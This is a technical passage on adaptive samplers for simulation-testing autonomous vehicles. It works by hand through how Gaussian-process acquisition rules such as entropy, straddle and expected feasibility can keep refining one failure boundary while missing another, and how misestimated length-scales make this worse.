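# Why adaptive samplers keep refining one failure boundary and miss others

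## How adaptive samplers look for failure boundaries

Engineers test autonomous vehicles and robots in simulation before they risk hardware. Each test runs one scenario, which sets a value for each thing the engineers have decided to vary, such as the current, the time limit or the position of an obstacle. The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as more things vary. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated underwater mission with three movable obstacles, each with an east and a north coordinate. Trying ten values for each of the six coordinates would take a million missions, and one simulated mission may last several hours. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (Cole, Gramacy and colleagues, 2021) calculates that random sampling needs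 more than 100 million runs to estimate a failure probability as low as one in ten thousand to within about one in a million.

An adaptive sampler is an algorithm that uses the results so far to pick the next scenario to simulate. A common version picks scenarios close to a boundary between success and failure. This can take far fewer simulations than spreading tests evenly, but the sampler may find one boundary and keep refining it until it has used all the available simulations, without ever testing near another.

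### An underwater vehicle in a current

This section defines its terms with a made-up example, which is much simpler than the missions that Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley simulate in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2019). An unmanned vehicle travels due east along a planned track. The engineers vary the speed of the current across the track, from 2 metres per second southward to 2 metres per second northward, and the position of one obstacle, from 200 metres south of the track to 200 metres north. The *test space* is the set of all scenarios that they could simulate. Here it is a rectangle, with current along one side and obstacle position along the other. Each further parameter would add a dimension.

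For every scenario $x$ the simulator returns a *performance measure* $f(x)$, in this case the closest distance in metres between vehicle and obstacle. The engineers set a *pass threshold* $T$ of 10 metres, and the vehicle fails when $f(x)$ is below $T$. Mullins and colleagues build their scores in the same way, from a continuous metric such as distance and a threshold that turns it into success or failure. (Cole and colleagues put failure above the threshold, which changes a sign and nothing else.)

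Suppose the vehicle easily clears the obstacle when there is no current, wherever the obstacle lies. A strong northward current sweeps the vehicle too close to an obstacle just north of the track, and a strong southward current sweeps it too close to one just south. The test space then contains two *failure regions*, connected patches of failing scenarios with passing scenarios between them. The edge of each region, where $f(x) = T$, is a *failure boundary*, a curve in the test space rather than a place in the sea.

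Some problems have more than two failure regions. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) has an example with four, and a standard test function that Cole and colleagues use has six. The regions also don't have to lie where a tester would first look. In the dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) objects to worst-case testing because a system may have failure modes away from the conditions that seem worst. A tester who thought northward currents were the danger would run many hard tests and never see the southern region.

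### The adaptive loop

The sampler has no results at the start, so it begins with an *initial design*, a set of tests placed at random or evenly over the test space. A common choice is the Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. This covers the full range of every parameter, but whole corners of the test space can still be empty because the rule treats each parameter separately. Cole and colleagues use a rule of thumb of ten initial tests per parameter, which means 30 of 200 tests for a function with three parameters and 60 of 500 for one with six. For a function with two parameters, they found that 10 initial tests out of 30 were enough.

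The sampler then fits a *surrogate model* to these results. This is a statistical model that takes little compute to run. It predicts the outcomes of scenarios that have not been simulated yet and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The sampler then uses an *acquisition function* to score every candidate scenario, and runs the one with the highest score next. Most of these functions give higher scores to scenarios with a predicted result close to the threshold, a large uncertainty, or some mixture of the two, and the mixture matters a great deal. The search for the highest score is approximate. Cole and colleagues score a small random set of candidates, about ten per parameter, and then climb from the best of them to the nearest peak of the score. They find that the random start helps when the surrogate model has become overconfident about a misplaced boundary.

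The simulator runs the chosen scenario, and the sampler adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate model. This cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

This approach has many variations. With a computing cluster, it makes sense to run a batch of scenarios per round, and Mullins takes the highest-scoring batch from a random pool. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) picks three scenarios per round: one where the surrogate model is most uncertain, one that refines a predicted boundary, and one inside a predicted failure region.

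*ROBOGATE* (2026), a framework for testing robot control policies in simulation, adapts only once. After a Latin hypercube stage, it divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and keeps those in which the robot succeeded in 30 to 70% of runs. The second stage runs 10,000 more tests, all in the region where every continuous parameter falls in a kept bin, so none of them sample a boundary outside that region.

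### What a Gaussian process predicts

The usual surrogate model is a *Gaussian process*. It gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation at every point of the test space, on the assumption that similar scenarios tend to have similar results. A function called the kernel states how similar. The most common one, the squared-exponential kernel, has for a single parameter the form

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

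where $s$ is the prior standard deviation and $\ell$ the length-scale. With several parameters each can have a length-scale of its own, so the vehicle example would have one in metres per second and one in metres.

Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of the $n$ results so far, $K$ the table of kernel values between every pair of tests, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the list of kernel values between a new scenario $x$ and each test. If $m$ is the result that the model expects before it has any data, and repeated runs of a scenario give the same result, the predictions at $x$ are

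$$\mu_n(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1})$$

$$\sigma_n(x) = \sqrt{s^2 - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The mean starts at $m$ and moves toward the results of nearby tests. The standard deviation starts at $s$, and nearby tests bring it down.

With a single test, the equations are simple enough to work out by hand. For a scenario at distance $d$ from the test, the mean is $m + r(y_1 - m)$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$. In this example, the current stays at 1.5 metres per second northward, and $m = 40$, $s = 20$ and $\ell = 50$, all in metres. One test, with the obstacle 60 metres north of the track, gives a closest distance of 12 metres, a narrow pass. The table below shows the model's predictions at other obstacle positions, with the probability that $f$ lies below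 10 metres in the last column.

| Obstacle position | Distance from the test | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m north | 10 m | 12.6 m | 4.0 m | 26% |
| 110 m north | 50 m | 23.0 m | 15.9 m | 21% |
| 90 m south | 150 m | 39.7 m | 20.0 m | 7% |

The length-scale sets how far from a test its result affects the model's predictions. At a fifth of a length-scale, the prediction is nearly the measured value, and at three length-scales it is back to what it was before the test. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* gives the rule of thumb that one generally cannot extrapolate more than one length-scale from the data. The prior standard deviation sets how widely the model's predictions spread around $m$ where there are no tests nearby, and therefore the chance of failure it assigns to an unexplored part of the test space. In the table that chance is 7%, and it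 comes almost entirely from $m$ and $s$.

The second equation does not include the results $\mathbf{y}$, so once $\ell$ and $s$ are fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the tests lie. Another test at the northern boundary lowers the uncertainty there, whatever the outcome, and leaves it at 20 metres in the far south. But in practice many samplers re-estimate $\ell$ and $s$ as they go. Cole and colleagues choose the values that make the observed results most probable. Moss and colleagues, who use a different kernel, fix both at about 0.90 in advance.

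### Precision, coverage and sensitivity

Mullins and colleagues proposed two measures of a sampler's performance in 2017. *Precision* is the share of tests that fall close to a true boundary, and *coverage* is the share of all true boundaries that has a test close by. They counted a test as close if it lay within 5% of a boundary for precision, and within 1% for coverage. Their 2019 article uses 0.01 units for precision, so the percentages in the two articles are not directly comparable. Cole and colleagues report a third measure, *sensitivity*, which is the share of the true failure volume that the surrogate model classifies as failure. In the vehicle example, this is the share of truly failing scenarios for which the predicted mean is below 10 metres.

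Suppose the underwater vehicle has two failure regions, one in the north and one in the south, that are mirror images of each other. The sampler is run twice, with 200 tests each time, and in both runs none of the ten initial tests lands near either boundary. In run A, the sampler places all 190 remaining tests along the northern boundary, and the surrogate model predicts success everywhere in the south. In run B, it places 95 tests along each boundary, which is enough to cover both.

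| | Tests near the northern boundary | Tests near the southern boundary | Precision | Coverage | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 190 | 0 | 95% | 50% | about 50% |
| Run B | 95 | 95 | 95% | 100% | close to 100% |

Precision is the same in both runs, although run A missed half of the boundaries. Coverage and sensitivity both reflect the loss, but sensitivity weights each region by its area rather than by the length of its boundary. If the southern region were long and thin, with the same boundary length as the northern one but a third of its area, run A would still have a coverage of 50%, but its sensitivity would be about 75%.

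A fall in precision may even be a good sign. On a two-dimensional test function, Mullins saw precision begin to drop once coverage reached 100%, because the sampler had saturated the boundaries and moved on to the rest of the test space.

All of these measures require knowing the true boundaries. Researchers therefore compute them on artificial functions, where checking a point takes little computation. Cole and colleagues, for example, classify between five and ten million points to measure sensitivity. Mullins didn't know the true boundaries for a realistic vehicle simulation, so he used substitutes, including the distance between neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes. That measure improves as a sampler refines a boundary it has already found, even if it has missed another.

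### When concentration becomes lock-in

The sampler is meant to concentrate tests at a boundary, so the 190 tests in the north are not in themselves a fault. Field trials are expensive, and Mullins and colleagues see no sense in running them on scenarios whose outcome is already certain. Comparing two nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes also helps an engineer find the cause. In one of their examples, changing an obstacle's coordinate from 0.80 to 0.79 makes the difference between a collision and a mission in which the vehicle avoids the obstacle and turns back for its recovery point. Tests near the boundary also help when estimating a failure probability. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* explains that a surrogate model that is inaccurate near the boundary puts scenarios on the wrong side of it, which introduces error into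 the estimate.

Run A is a bad run because it never visited the southern boundary, and its 200 results may contain no sign that this boundary exists. If the vehicle had only the northern failure region, the run would be close to ideal. Cole and colleagues call it vital to identify every separate failure region when the aim is to estimate a failure probability. Mullins and colleagues address the same concern in their 2017 article, where they call for continued exploration instead of oversampling regions already covered.

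*Lock-in* here means continued sampling of a known failure boundary while another remains unvisited. It is temporary if the sampler would leave with more budget, and permanent otherwise. For example, if run A continued and its 260th test fell in the south, close enough to reveal the second region, its lock-in at 200 tests was temporary. If it would stay in the north however many tests it had, the lock-in was permanent. The first 200 tests could be the same in both cases, so a tester who stops there cannot tell from their positions alone whether the lock-in is temporary or permanent.

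For a tester with a fixed budget, the difference may not matter much. Moss and colleagues note that their rule for exploring uncertain places will cover the whole test space in the limit, but that the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. Doubling the number of tests makes fitting take about eight times as long, so a sampler that would have turned south at its 20,000th test may never run that many.

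## How each scoring rule chooses between two boundaries, worked by hand

A sampler leaves a known failure boundary when a scenario elsewhere scores higher than every scenario on that boundary. Most acquisition functions need only each scenario's predicted mean and standard deviation, so a made-up case with two boundaries is enough to compare them.

### One boundary found, one hidden

In this constructed case, the pass threshold is 0 and the system fails below it. The sampler has found one failure boundary and run tests along it. The estimated boundary is where the predicted mean is 0. The largest standard deviation on the estimated boundary is $c$, which shrinks as tests accumulate. A second failure region lies in an untested part of the test space. The predicted mean there is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the predicted chance of failure at each point is 6.7%. The case ignores points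 slightly off the estimated boundary, which can score a little higher than those on it.

The far south in the underwater vehicle example has the same numbers in other units, with a mean 30 metres above the threshold and a standard deviation of 20 metres. In both cases, the mean is 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold. We call this distance the *gap*.

While the model's parameters stay fixed, further tests on the known boundary change only $c$. Most rules therefore have a leaving point, a value of $c$ below which the unvisited area scores higher. The higher a rule's leaving point, the earlier the sampler moves to that area. If a rule has no leaving point, the sampler keeps testing the known boundary.

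### Uncertainty sampling and entropy

Uncertainty sampling picks the scenario whose outcome is closest to a coin toss. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the chance of failure is

$$p(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

and the score is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is the chance that the model misclassifies the scenario. A common alternative is the entropy,

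$$H(x) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Reliability engineers often use the ratio $|\mu-T|/\sigma$, known as the U function, and test where it is smallest. All three rank scenarios in the same order.

On the estimated boundary, $p$ is 0.5 for any $c$ above zero, since half of the predicted distribution lies on each side of the threshold. The entropy there is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum. In the unvisited area it is 0.245, so the entropy rule selects the boundary whether $c$ is 0.5 or 0.0001. In the vehicle example, it selects another test where the model already predicts the closest distance to within a few millimetres before it selects any test in the far south.

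On a continuous test space this lock-in is permanent. The predicted mean varies smoothly between tested failures and tested passes, so it must cross the threshold somewhere between them. Testing a scenario on the crossing settles only that scenario, and the boundary still runs through untested scenarios beside it. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), Bryan, Schneider and colleagues warn that both the misclassification rule and the entropy rule keep choosing points near the first boundary point they find.

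In practice, samplers often score a finite list of candidates instead of the whole space. The candidate nearest the estimated boundary is then slightly off it, and beats the unvisited area only if its gap is below 1.5. Suppose the test space is a square of side 1, the known boundary has length 1, and the predicted mean changes by 5 per unit of distance across it. Candidates within $0.3c$ of the boundary on either side, a strip of area $0.6c$, beat the unvisited area. The table gives the chance that a new random list has no candidate in that strip, in which case the sampler can sample elsewhere in that round.

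| $c$ | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | practically 0 |
| 0.02 | 79% | below 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 55% |

A sampler choosing from a short list of candidates can leave the known boundary by chance, but this becomes less likely as the list grows and approximates the continuous case. With two parameters, Cole and colleagues' search would start from about 20 candidates and then climb to a peak of the score, which can lead it back to the known boundary.

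A shorter list of candidates doesn't always help. When Bryan and colleagues tested the entropy rule on a two-dimensional function, it didn't reach 99% accuracy within 10,000 tests with either 1,000 or 31 candidates per round. Part of that function is nearly flat and close to the threshold. The strip is much wider where the slope is small, which may be why the shorter list didn't help.

When a sampler chooses from a fixed list and its measurements are noisy, it can measure the same candidate repeatedly and ignore the others, as Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) describe in *An (ε, δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*. For example, a candidate's true result might be 0.01 above the threshold, with measurement noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. After $n$ measurements, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. The sampler moves to the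 unvisited area only when the gap reaches 1.5 standard deviations, which takes about 225 measurements.

### The straddle rule

Bryan and colleagues proposed the *straddle* score to make a sampler explore as well as refine:

$$\text{straddle}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x)-T|.$$

The unvisited area scores $1.96 - 1.5 = 0.46$, and the boundary scores $1.96c$. The sampler leaves the boundary for the unvisited area once $c$ falls below about 0.235, which is 4.7 metres in the vehicle example.

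How many tests this takes depends on the length-scale. With the squared-exponential kernel, one test brings the standard deviation below 0.235 for every scenario within 0.24 length-scales of it, so tests about half a length-scale apart are enough along a curved boundary. But they must cover the whole known boundary, because the sampler always runs the scenario with the highest score, and a single poorly covered stretch can keep it there.

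The straddle rule can also keep sampling the known boundary forever. If the mean in the unvisited area were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the score there would be −0.54. The score on the boundary is $1.96c$, which is always above zero, so refinement would never bring it below the score in the unvisited area. The same holds for any gap above 1.96, where the modeled chance of failure is below 2.5%. A sampler with a random candidate list could still move to the unvisited area, but only in a round where every candidate near the known boundary scored below −0.54.

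Products of two measures avoid this. Bryan and colleagues also multiply the chance of misclassification by the standard deviation. The boundary then scores $0.5c$ and the unvisited area 0.067, so the leaving point is 0.134. Another of their products, entropy times variance, comes from earlier work on finding local peaks and troughs. Its leaving point is much higher, 0.59, because the boundary's score falls with the square of $c$. Both products stay above zero in the unvisited area however large the gap, so the lock-in always ends, though it may last a very long time.

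### Calling an area safe without testing it

The number 1.96 in the straddle rule is a choice. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, replace it with an adjustable confidence multiplier, here $b$. The sampler in the constructed case then leaves when

$$c < 1 - \frac{1.5}{b}.$$

The leaving point is 0.5 when $b = 3$ and 0.75 when $b = 6$. When $b$ is 1.5 or below, the sampler never leaves. As $b$ grows, the rule approaches plain variance sampling, which tests wherever the standard deviation is largest. Bryan and colleagues note that variance sampling avoids getting stuck at a boundary but spends many tests on the edges of the test space and ends up covering everything.

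Gotovos and colleagues also use the multiplier to decide when a point needs no more tests. Their algorithm gives each point an interval from $\mu - b\sigma$ to $\mu + b\sigma$ and intersects it with the point's earlier intervals, so the interval never widens. Once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, within a small accuracy margin, the algorithm permanently classifies the point and removes it from the list of points to test.

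In the unvisited area, a multiplier of 1 gives an interval from 0.5 to 2.5, which lies entirely above the threshold. The algorithm therefore classifies the area as safe in the first round without testing it, finishes refining the known boundary, and stops. The tester receives a complete map that marks the second failure region as passing. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from −0.46 to 3.46, which includes the threshold, so the area stays unclassified.

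Points on the known boundary drop off the list once their intervals are narrower than the accuracy margin, so the algorithm cannot refine that boundary forever. It continues until the list is empty, so it eventually tests any area that stays on the list. However, it can wrongly classify an area as safe and remove it before testing it. A larger multiplier reduces this risk but requires more tests. Gotovos and colleagues used a multiplier of 3 in their experiments, which would rule out an unvisited area only if its gap were above 3, meaning a failure chance below about 0.13%.

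They also tried a straddle sampler on a different problem, where the threshold was a fixed share of the function's unknown maximum and the sampler had to estimate both together. It settled on a wrong estimate of the maximum and never corrected it, which they attributed to too little exploration.

### Expected feasibility and margins around the threshold

Reliability engineers came to the problem of several failure regions from another direction. Bichon, Eldred and colleagues (2007), in *Multimodal Reliability Assessment for Complex Engineering Applications using Efficient Global Optimization*, object that standard reliability methods search for a single most probable failure point and approximate the boundary around it. Their *expected feasibility function*, best known from a 2008 article, scores how far inside a band around the threshold the result should fall:

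$$\text{EFF}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(2\sigma(x) - |f(x)-T|,\ 0\right)\right].$$

The band reaches two standard deviations to either side, and UQpy, a Python library for uncertainty quantification, has 2 as its default for this tolerance. To work out the score by hand, let $u$ be the gap, $\varphi$ the standard normal density and $h(t) = t\,\Phi(t) + \varphi(t)$. Then

$$\text{EFF} = \sigma\left[h(u+2) - 2h(u) + h(u-2)\right].$$

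The boundary scores $1.219c$ and the unvisited area scores 0.639, so the sampler leaves the boundary once $c$ is below 0.52, more than twice the value at which it leaves under the straddle rule. The score is positive at every gap because part of the predicted distribution always lies inside the band. At a gap of 2.5, the sampler leaves once $c$ is below 0.16, whereas under the straddle rule it never leaves.

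Other rules fix a margin in advance. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, start from the ratio $\sigma/|\mu-T|$, which ranks scenarios exactly as uncertainty sampling does. They point out that a sampler can get "stuck" where the mean is extremely close to the threshold, since the denominator goes to zero there. Their remedy is a small floor $\epsilon$:

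$$a(x) = \frac{\sigma(x)}{\max(\epsilon, |\mu(x)-T|)}.$$

With a floor of 0.1, the boundary scores $10c$ and the unvisited area scores 0.67, so the sampler leaves the boundary when $c$ reaches 0.067. Without the floor, it would never leave. Adding the floor adds almost no computation.

Ishibashi and colleagues also use a margin, but their score is the smallest of three probabilities: that the result is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it lies outside a margin around the threshold. On the known boundary, the first two stay at 0.5. The third falls as tests accumulate, because the model assigns more probability to results inside the margin, where either classification is acceptable. With a margin of 0.1 on each side, the leaving point is 0.055.

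### A random multiplier

In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024) keep the straddle formula but draw a new multiplier $b$ in every round. The square of $b$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the chance that $b$ exceeds a value $z$ is $\exp(-z^2/2)$, and the mean of $b$ is $\sqrt{2\pi}/2$, or about 1.25. They also set negative scores to zero, which changes nothing in the constructed case because the boundary's score is positive.

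The mean multiplier is below 1.5, so a sampler that always used it would never leave. The occasional large draw makes the difference. The unvisited area wins a round if $b$ is above $1.5/(1-c)$, which has probability

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1.5}{1-c}\right)^2\right).$$

At $c = 0.5$ this is 1.1%, at $c = 0.1$ it is 25%, and it approaches 32% as $c$ goes to zero. The sampler occasionally visits the other boundary while its estimate of the first is still rough, and does so more often as that estimate becomes sharper, so there is no single point at which it leaves the first boundary.

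Inatsu and colleagues illustrate the effect on a one-dimensional function with two separate peaks above the threshold. The sampler started from the top of one peak. With the multiplier fixed at 1, it chose only points with a predicted mean close to the threshold. With the multiplier fixed at 10, it spaced its 20 tests almost evenly. With a random multiplier, it did neither.

### Scores that add up the whole test space

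All the rules so far score a candidate by the prediction at that candidate. *Stepwise uncertainty reduction* instead scores it by how much uncertainty is expected to remain over the whole test space after a test there. A common measure of uncertainty at a point is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 on the known boundary and 0.062 in the unvisited area. The rule integrates this measure over the space and picks the test expected to leave the lowest total.

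Points near the boundary have higher values than points in the unvisited area, but they fill only a thin strip. In the unit square from before, with a boundary of length 1 and a slope of 5, the strip's total contribution is about $0.113c$, and it goes to zero as the sampler refines the boundary. If the unvisited area covers a quarter of the square, it contributes 0.0156 regardless of $c$.

The rule compares how much each candidate test would remove. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.2, a test in the middle of the unvisited area removes about 0.0035 on average. A test on the boundary can't remove more than the $0.113c$ left there, so the sampler must leave by the time $c$ falls to about 0.03. It should leave earlier, since one test clears only the stretch near it. If a test cleared a fifth of the boundary, the sampler would leave when $c$ is about 0.15. This rough estimate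 is below the straddle rule's 0.235, so integrating over the space doesn't necessarily make a sampler leave sooner, but it does rule out permanent lock-in in this case.

Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018) use a different measure, *contour entropy*, in *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*. At each point, the result can be clearly below the threshold, within a tolerance of it, or clearly above it. They compute the entropy of the probabilities of these three outcomes, average it over the space, and choose the test that should reduce the average most per unit of resources used.

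The tolerance is two standard deviations at each point. In the constructed case, the model gives a 95% probability that the result on the known boundary is within tolerance, so the entropy there is only 0.22 nats, whatever the value of $c$. In the unvisited area, which is also larger, the entropy at each point is higher, at 0.62 nats.

This rule takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must estimate an integral for every candidate. Marques and colleagues make it feasible by searching only a fixed set of candidates and approximating the entropy. Wang, Lin and Li (2015), in *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, treat the position of the boundary as the unknown and pick the group of tests expected to give the most information about it. They prefer this to stepwise uncertainty reduction when engineers want to know which events cause failure, not just how likely failure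 is.

### Rare failures make it worse

When failures are rare, a Gaussian process model of the system predicts a mean far from the failure threshold in unvisited areas, which makes the leaving points much lower. The table repeats the constructed case with larger gaps between the mean and the threshold, keeping the standard deviation in the unvisited area at 1.

| Rule | Gap 1.5 (6.7% failure) | Gap 2.5 (0.6%) | Gap 4 (0.003%) |
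|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling, entropy | never | never | never |
| Straddle, multiplier 1.96 | 0.235 | never | never |
| Straddle, multiplier 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | never |
| Misclassification × standard deviation | 0.134 | 0.012 | 0.00006 |
| Entropy × variance | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Expected feasibility | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.007 |
| Floor of 0.1 (Ngo and colleagues) | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
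| Margin of 0.1 (Ishibashi and colleagues) | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.024 |

The two rules with a fixed margin get only slightly worse as failures become rarer, though they look slow in the first column. When they leave a boundary depends mostly on the margin, which reflects how precisely the tester wants to locate the boundary. For the randomized straddle, the chance of a visit per round is at most 32% at a gap of 1.5, 4.4% at 2.5, and about one in 3,000 at 4.

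Suppose a system fails in one of every 10,000 scenarios and the prior matches this rate. Wherever there are no tests, the gap is then 3.7 and the standard straddle score is about −1.8, so once the sampler has found one boundary, the score does not direct it to others. The randomized version would visit untested regions at most about once in 1,000 rounds.

A low score for a single unlikely point is reasonable because the test would probably pass, but an unvisited area contains many such points. If the area had 1,000 patches, far enough apart to be independent and each with a gap of 2.5, the model's probabilities would imply failures in about six of them. The straddle rule would test none of them, because it scores each point separately. Rules that integrate over the space do add these small probabilities together, but each test still removes only its own patch's share of the total.

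### More parameters mean a longer stay

Temporary lock-in lasts until the sampler has covered the known boundary closely enough, and the number of tests this takes grows quickly with the number of parameters. With $d$ parameters, the boundary has $d-1$ dimensions. If it has length 1 along each dimension and the tests are 0.1 apart, covering it takes about $10^{d-1}$ tests.

| Parameters | Tests to cover the known boundary |
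|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 100,000 |

If the length-scale is about 0.2, the straddle rule needs a spacing of roughly 0.1 on a curve. The 100,000 tests for six parameters are 200 times the budget Cole and colleagues used.

These numbers are pessimistic because they assume the boundary varies equally with every parameter. If the length-scale were twice as long, allowing a spacing of 0.2, six parameters would need about 3,000 tests. If only three of the six parameters affected the outcome, and the model reflected this, about 100 tests would be enough.

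A random multiplier helps somewhat, since the sampler can leave the known boundary before it has finished refining it. With the gap at 1.5 and $c$ still at 0.5, it would sample the unvisited area five or six times in 500 rounds. But if some stretch of the known boundary kept $c$ at 0.8, the chance of sampling the unvisited area would be practically zero. In six dimensions, such a stretch may well remain after 500 tests.

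### What the convergence proofs promise

Uncertainty sampling has no guarantee on a continuous space, and the constructed case shows why a general guarantee is impossible. Gotovos and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues, and Inatsu and colleagues all point out that the straddle rule, with its fixed multiplier of 1.96, has no guarantee either.

Gotovos and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops after a bounded number of tests and that, with a chosen probability, it classifies every point correctly, up to a small error in the threshold. The proof requires a finite set of points, a function drawn from a known Gaussian process, and a multiplier that grows with the number of points and rounds. For 1,000 points and 95% confidence, the multiplier starts at about 4.6 and reaches 6.3 by the hundredth round. With these multipliers, the leaving point in the constructed case would be between 0.67 and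 0.76, so the sampler would explore almost as much as variance sampling. Gotovos and colleagues found the proof's multipliers too conservative and used 3 in practice, which the theorem does not cover.

Ngo and colleagues extend the guarantee to continuous spaces. Their proof relies on the floor $\epsilon$, which forces the sampler to eventually visit every part of an arbitrarily fine grid. To classify points with a confidence of two standard deviations and a floor of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 400 tests. The requirement rises from there with the *maximum information gain*, which measures how much a given number of tests can reveal about the function. For common kernels, this gain grows with the number of parameters.

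Inatsu and colleagues prove that the randomized straddle's expected average loss goes to zero in both finite and continuous spaces. They define the loss at a misclassified point as its distance from the threshold and average this loss over the test space, so a small failure region hardly affects the average. Missing a region that fills 0.1% of the space and lies 1 unit below the threshold on average adds only 0.001 to the average loss. With a prior variance of 1, the proven bound is at least $\sqrt{2/t}$ after $t$ tests, so it can't rule out a miss of that size before about two million tests. The actual loss may fall much faster than this bound.

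Ishibashi and colleagues prove a rule for when to stop. The chance that any classification is wrong by more than the margin is at most the sum of all the candidates' scores. In the constructed case, each unvisited candidate adds 0.067 to this sum, so fifteen of them are enough to keep the sampler running. At a gap of 4, a thousand unvisited candidates add only 0.03 in total, so the sampler could stop with 95% confidence without having tested any of them. They also cite a 2019 consistency proof by Bect and others for stepwise uncertainty reduction. It shows that the remaining uncertainty vanishes with unlimited tests, but it gives little information about a budget of a few hundred.

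Each of these proofs assumes the Gaussian process is correct, including its length-scale. A sampler that re-estimates the length-scale as it runs uses tests that lie mostly along the boundary it has already found.

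## The same case with a wrong length-scale

A scoring rule can send a sampler to an unvisited area only if the surrogate model assigns enough uncertainty to that area. A poor estimate of the length-scale or the prior standard deviation can therefore keep a sampler at the known boundary forever, even if it would have left under the same rule with the right values.

### One earlier test, three length-scales

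The constructed case has a pass threshold of 0, a predicted mean of 1.5 in the unvisited area and a prior standard deviation of 1. Suppose the sampler has run one test at a distance of 0.3 from a point in that area, in a test space of side 1. The test returned 1.5, exactly the prior mean, so the predicted mean at the point is 1.5 whatever the length-scale. With the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation there is

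$$\sigma = \sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{0.3^2}{\ell^2}\right)}.$$

| Length-scale | Standard deviation | Chance of failure | Straddle score | Leaving point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 6.7% | 0.46 | 0.235 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 3.0% | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3% | −0.42 | never |

Because the straddle score on the known boundary never falls to zero, the lock-in is temporary with a length-scale of 0.1 or 0.3 and permanent with 0.5. It becomes permanent at a length-scale of about 0.32.

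Whether this is a fault depends on the true length-scale. If it is 0.5, the nearby test is good evidence that the area passes, and tests are more useful elsewhere. If it is 0.1, the chance of failure at each point is about twenty times what the model predicts.

But a long length-scale also makes each test cover more of the known boundary, so $c$ falls after fewer tests. A sampler with a length-scale of 0.3 therefore doesn't necessarily stay there longer than one with 0.1.

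The problem would be worse if the earlier test had passed comfortably, with a result of 2.5, because the model would also predict a higher mean around it. With a length-scale of 0.3, the mean at the unvisited point would be 2.1 and the straddle score −0.55, so the sampler would never leave the boundary it is already refining. With a length-scale of 0.1, the score would still be 0.45.

Underestimating the prior standard deviation $s$ has the same effect. At points far from every test, the standard deviation equals $s$, so the straddle score is $1.96s - 1.5$, which is negative when $s$ is below 0.77. In the vehicle example, an estimate of 15 metres instead of 20 would make it negative. The two errors also combine. With a length-scale of 0.3, estimating $s$ as 0.96 instead of 1 is enough to make the lock-in permanent.

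Rules whose scores stay positive at every gap hold up better. As the length-scale rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5, the leaving point under expected feasibility falls from 0.52 to 0.28 and then 0.06. Under entropy times variance, it falls from 0.59 to 0.35 and then 0.10.

### How maximum likelihood chooses the values

The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, sets out the steps. Let $R$ be the table of correlations between tests, which depends only on the length-scale. For any given length-scale, the best estimate of the prior variance is

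$$\hat{s}^2 = \frac{(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1})^\top R^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1})}{n}.$$

The method then picks the length-scale that maximizes

$$-\frac{n}{2}\ln \hat{s}^2 - \frac{1}{2}\ln|R|,$$

where $|R|$ is the determinant of $R$. The second term grows with the length-scale, because $|R|$ approaches zero when the tests are strongly correlated. The first term falls if neighbouring tests have different results, since a long length-scale can account for the difference only with a large variance. Similar results therefore favour a long length-scale, and abrupt changes favour a short one.

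For two tests with a known prior mean, let $a$ and $b$ be the results minus that mean. If they have the same sign, the most likely correlation between the tests is $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. Otherwise it is zero, and the fitted length-scale is the shortest the software allows. The estimated variance is $(a^2+b^2)/2$ in both cases. The table applies these formulas to two tests 0.3 apart.

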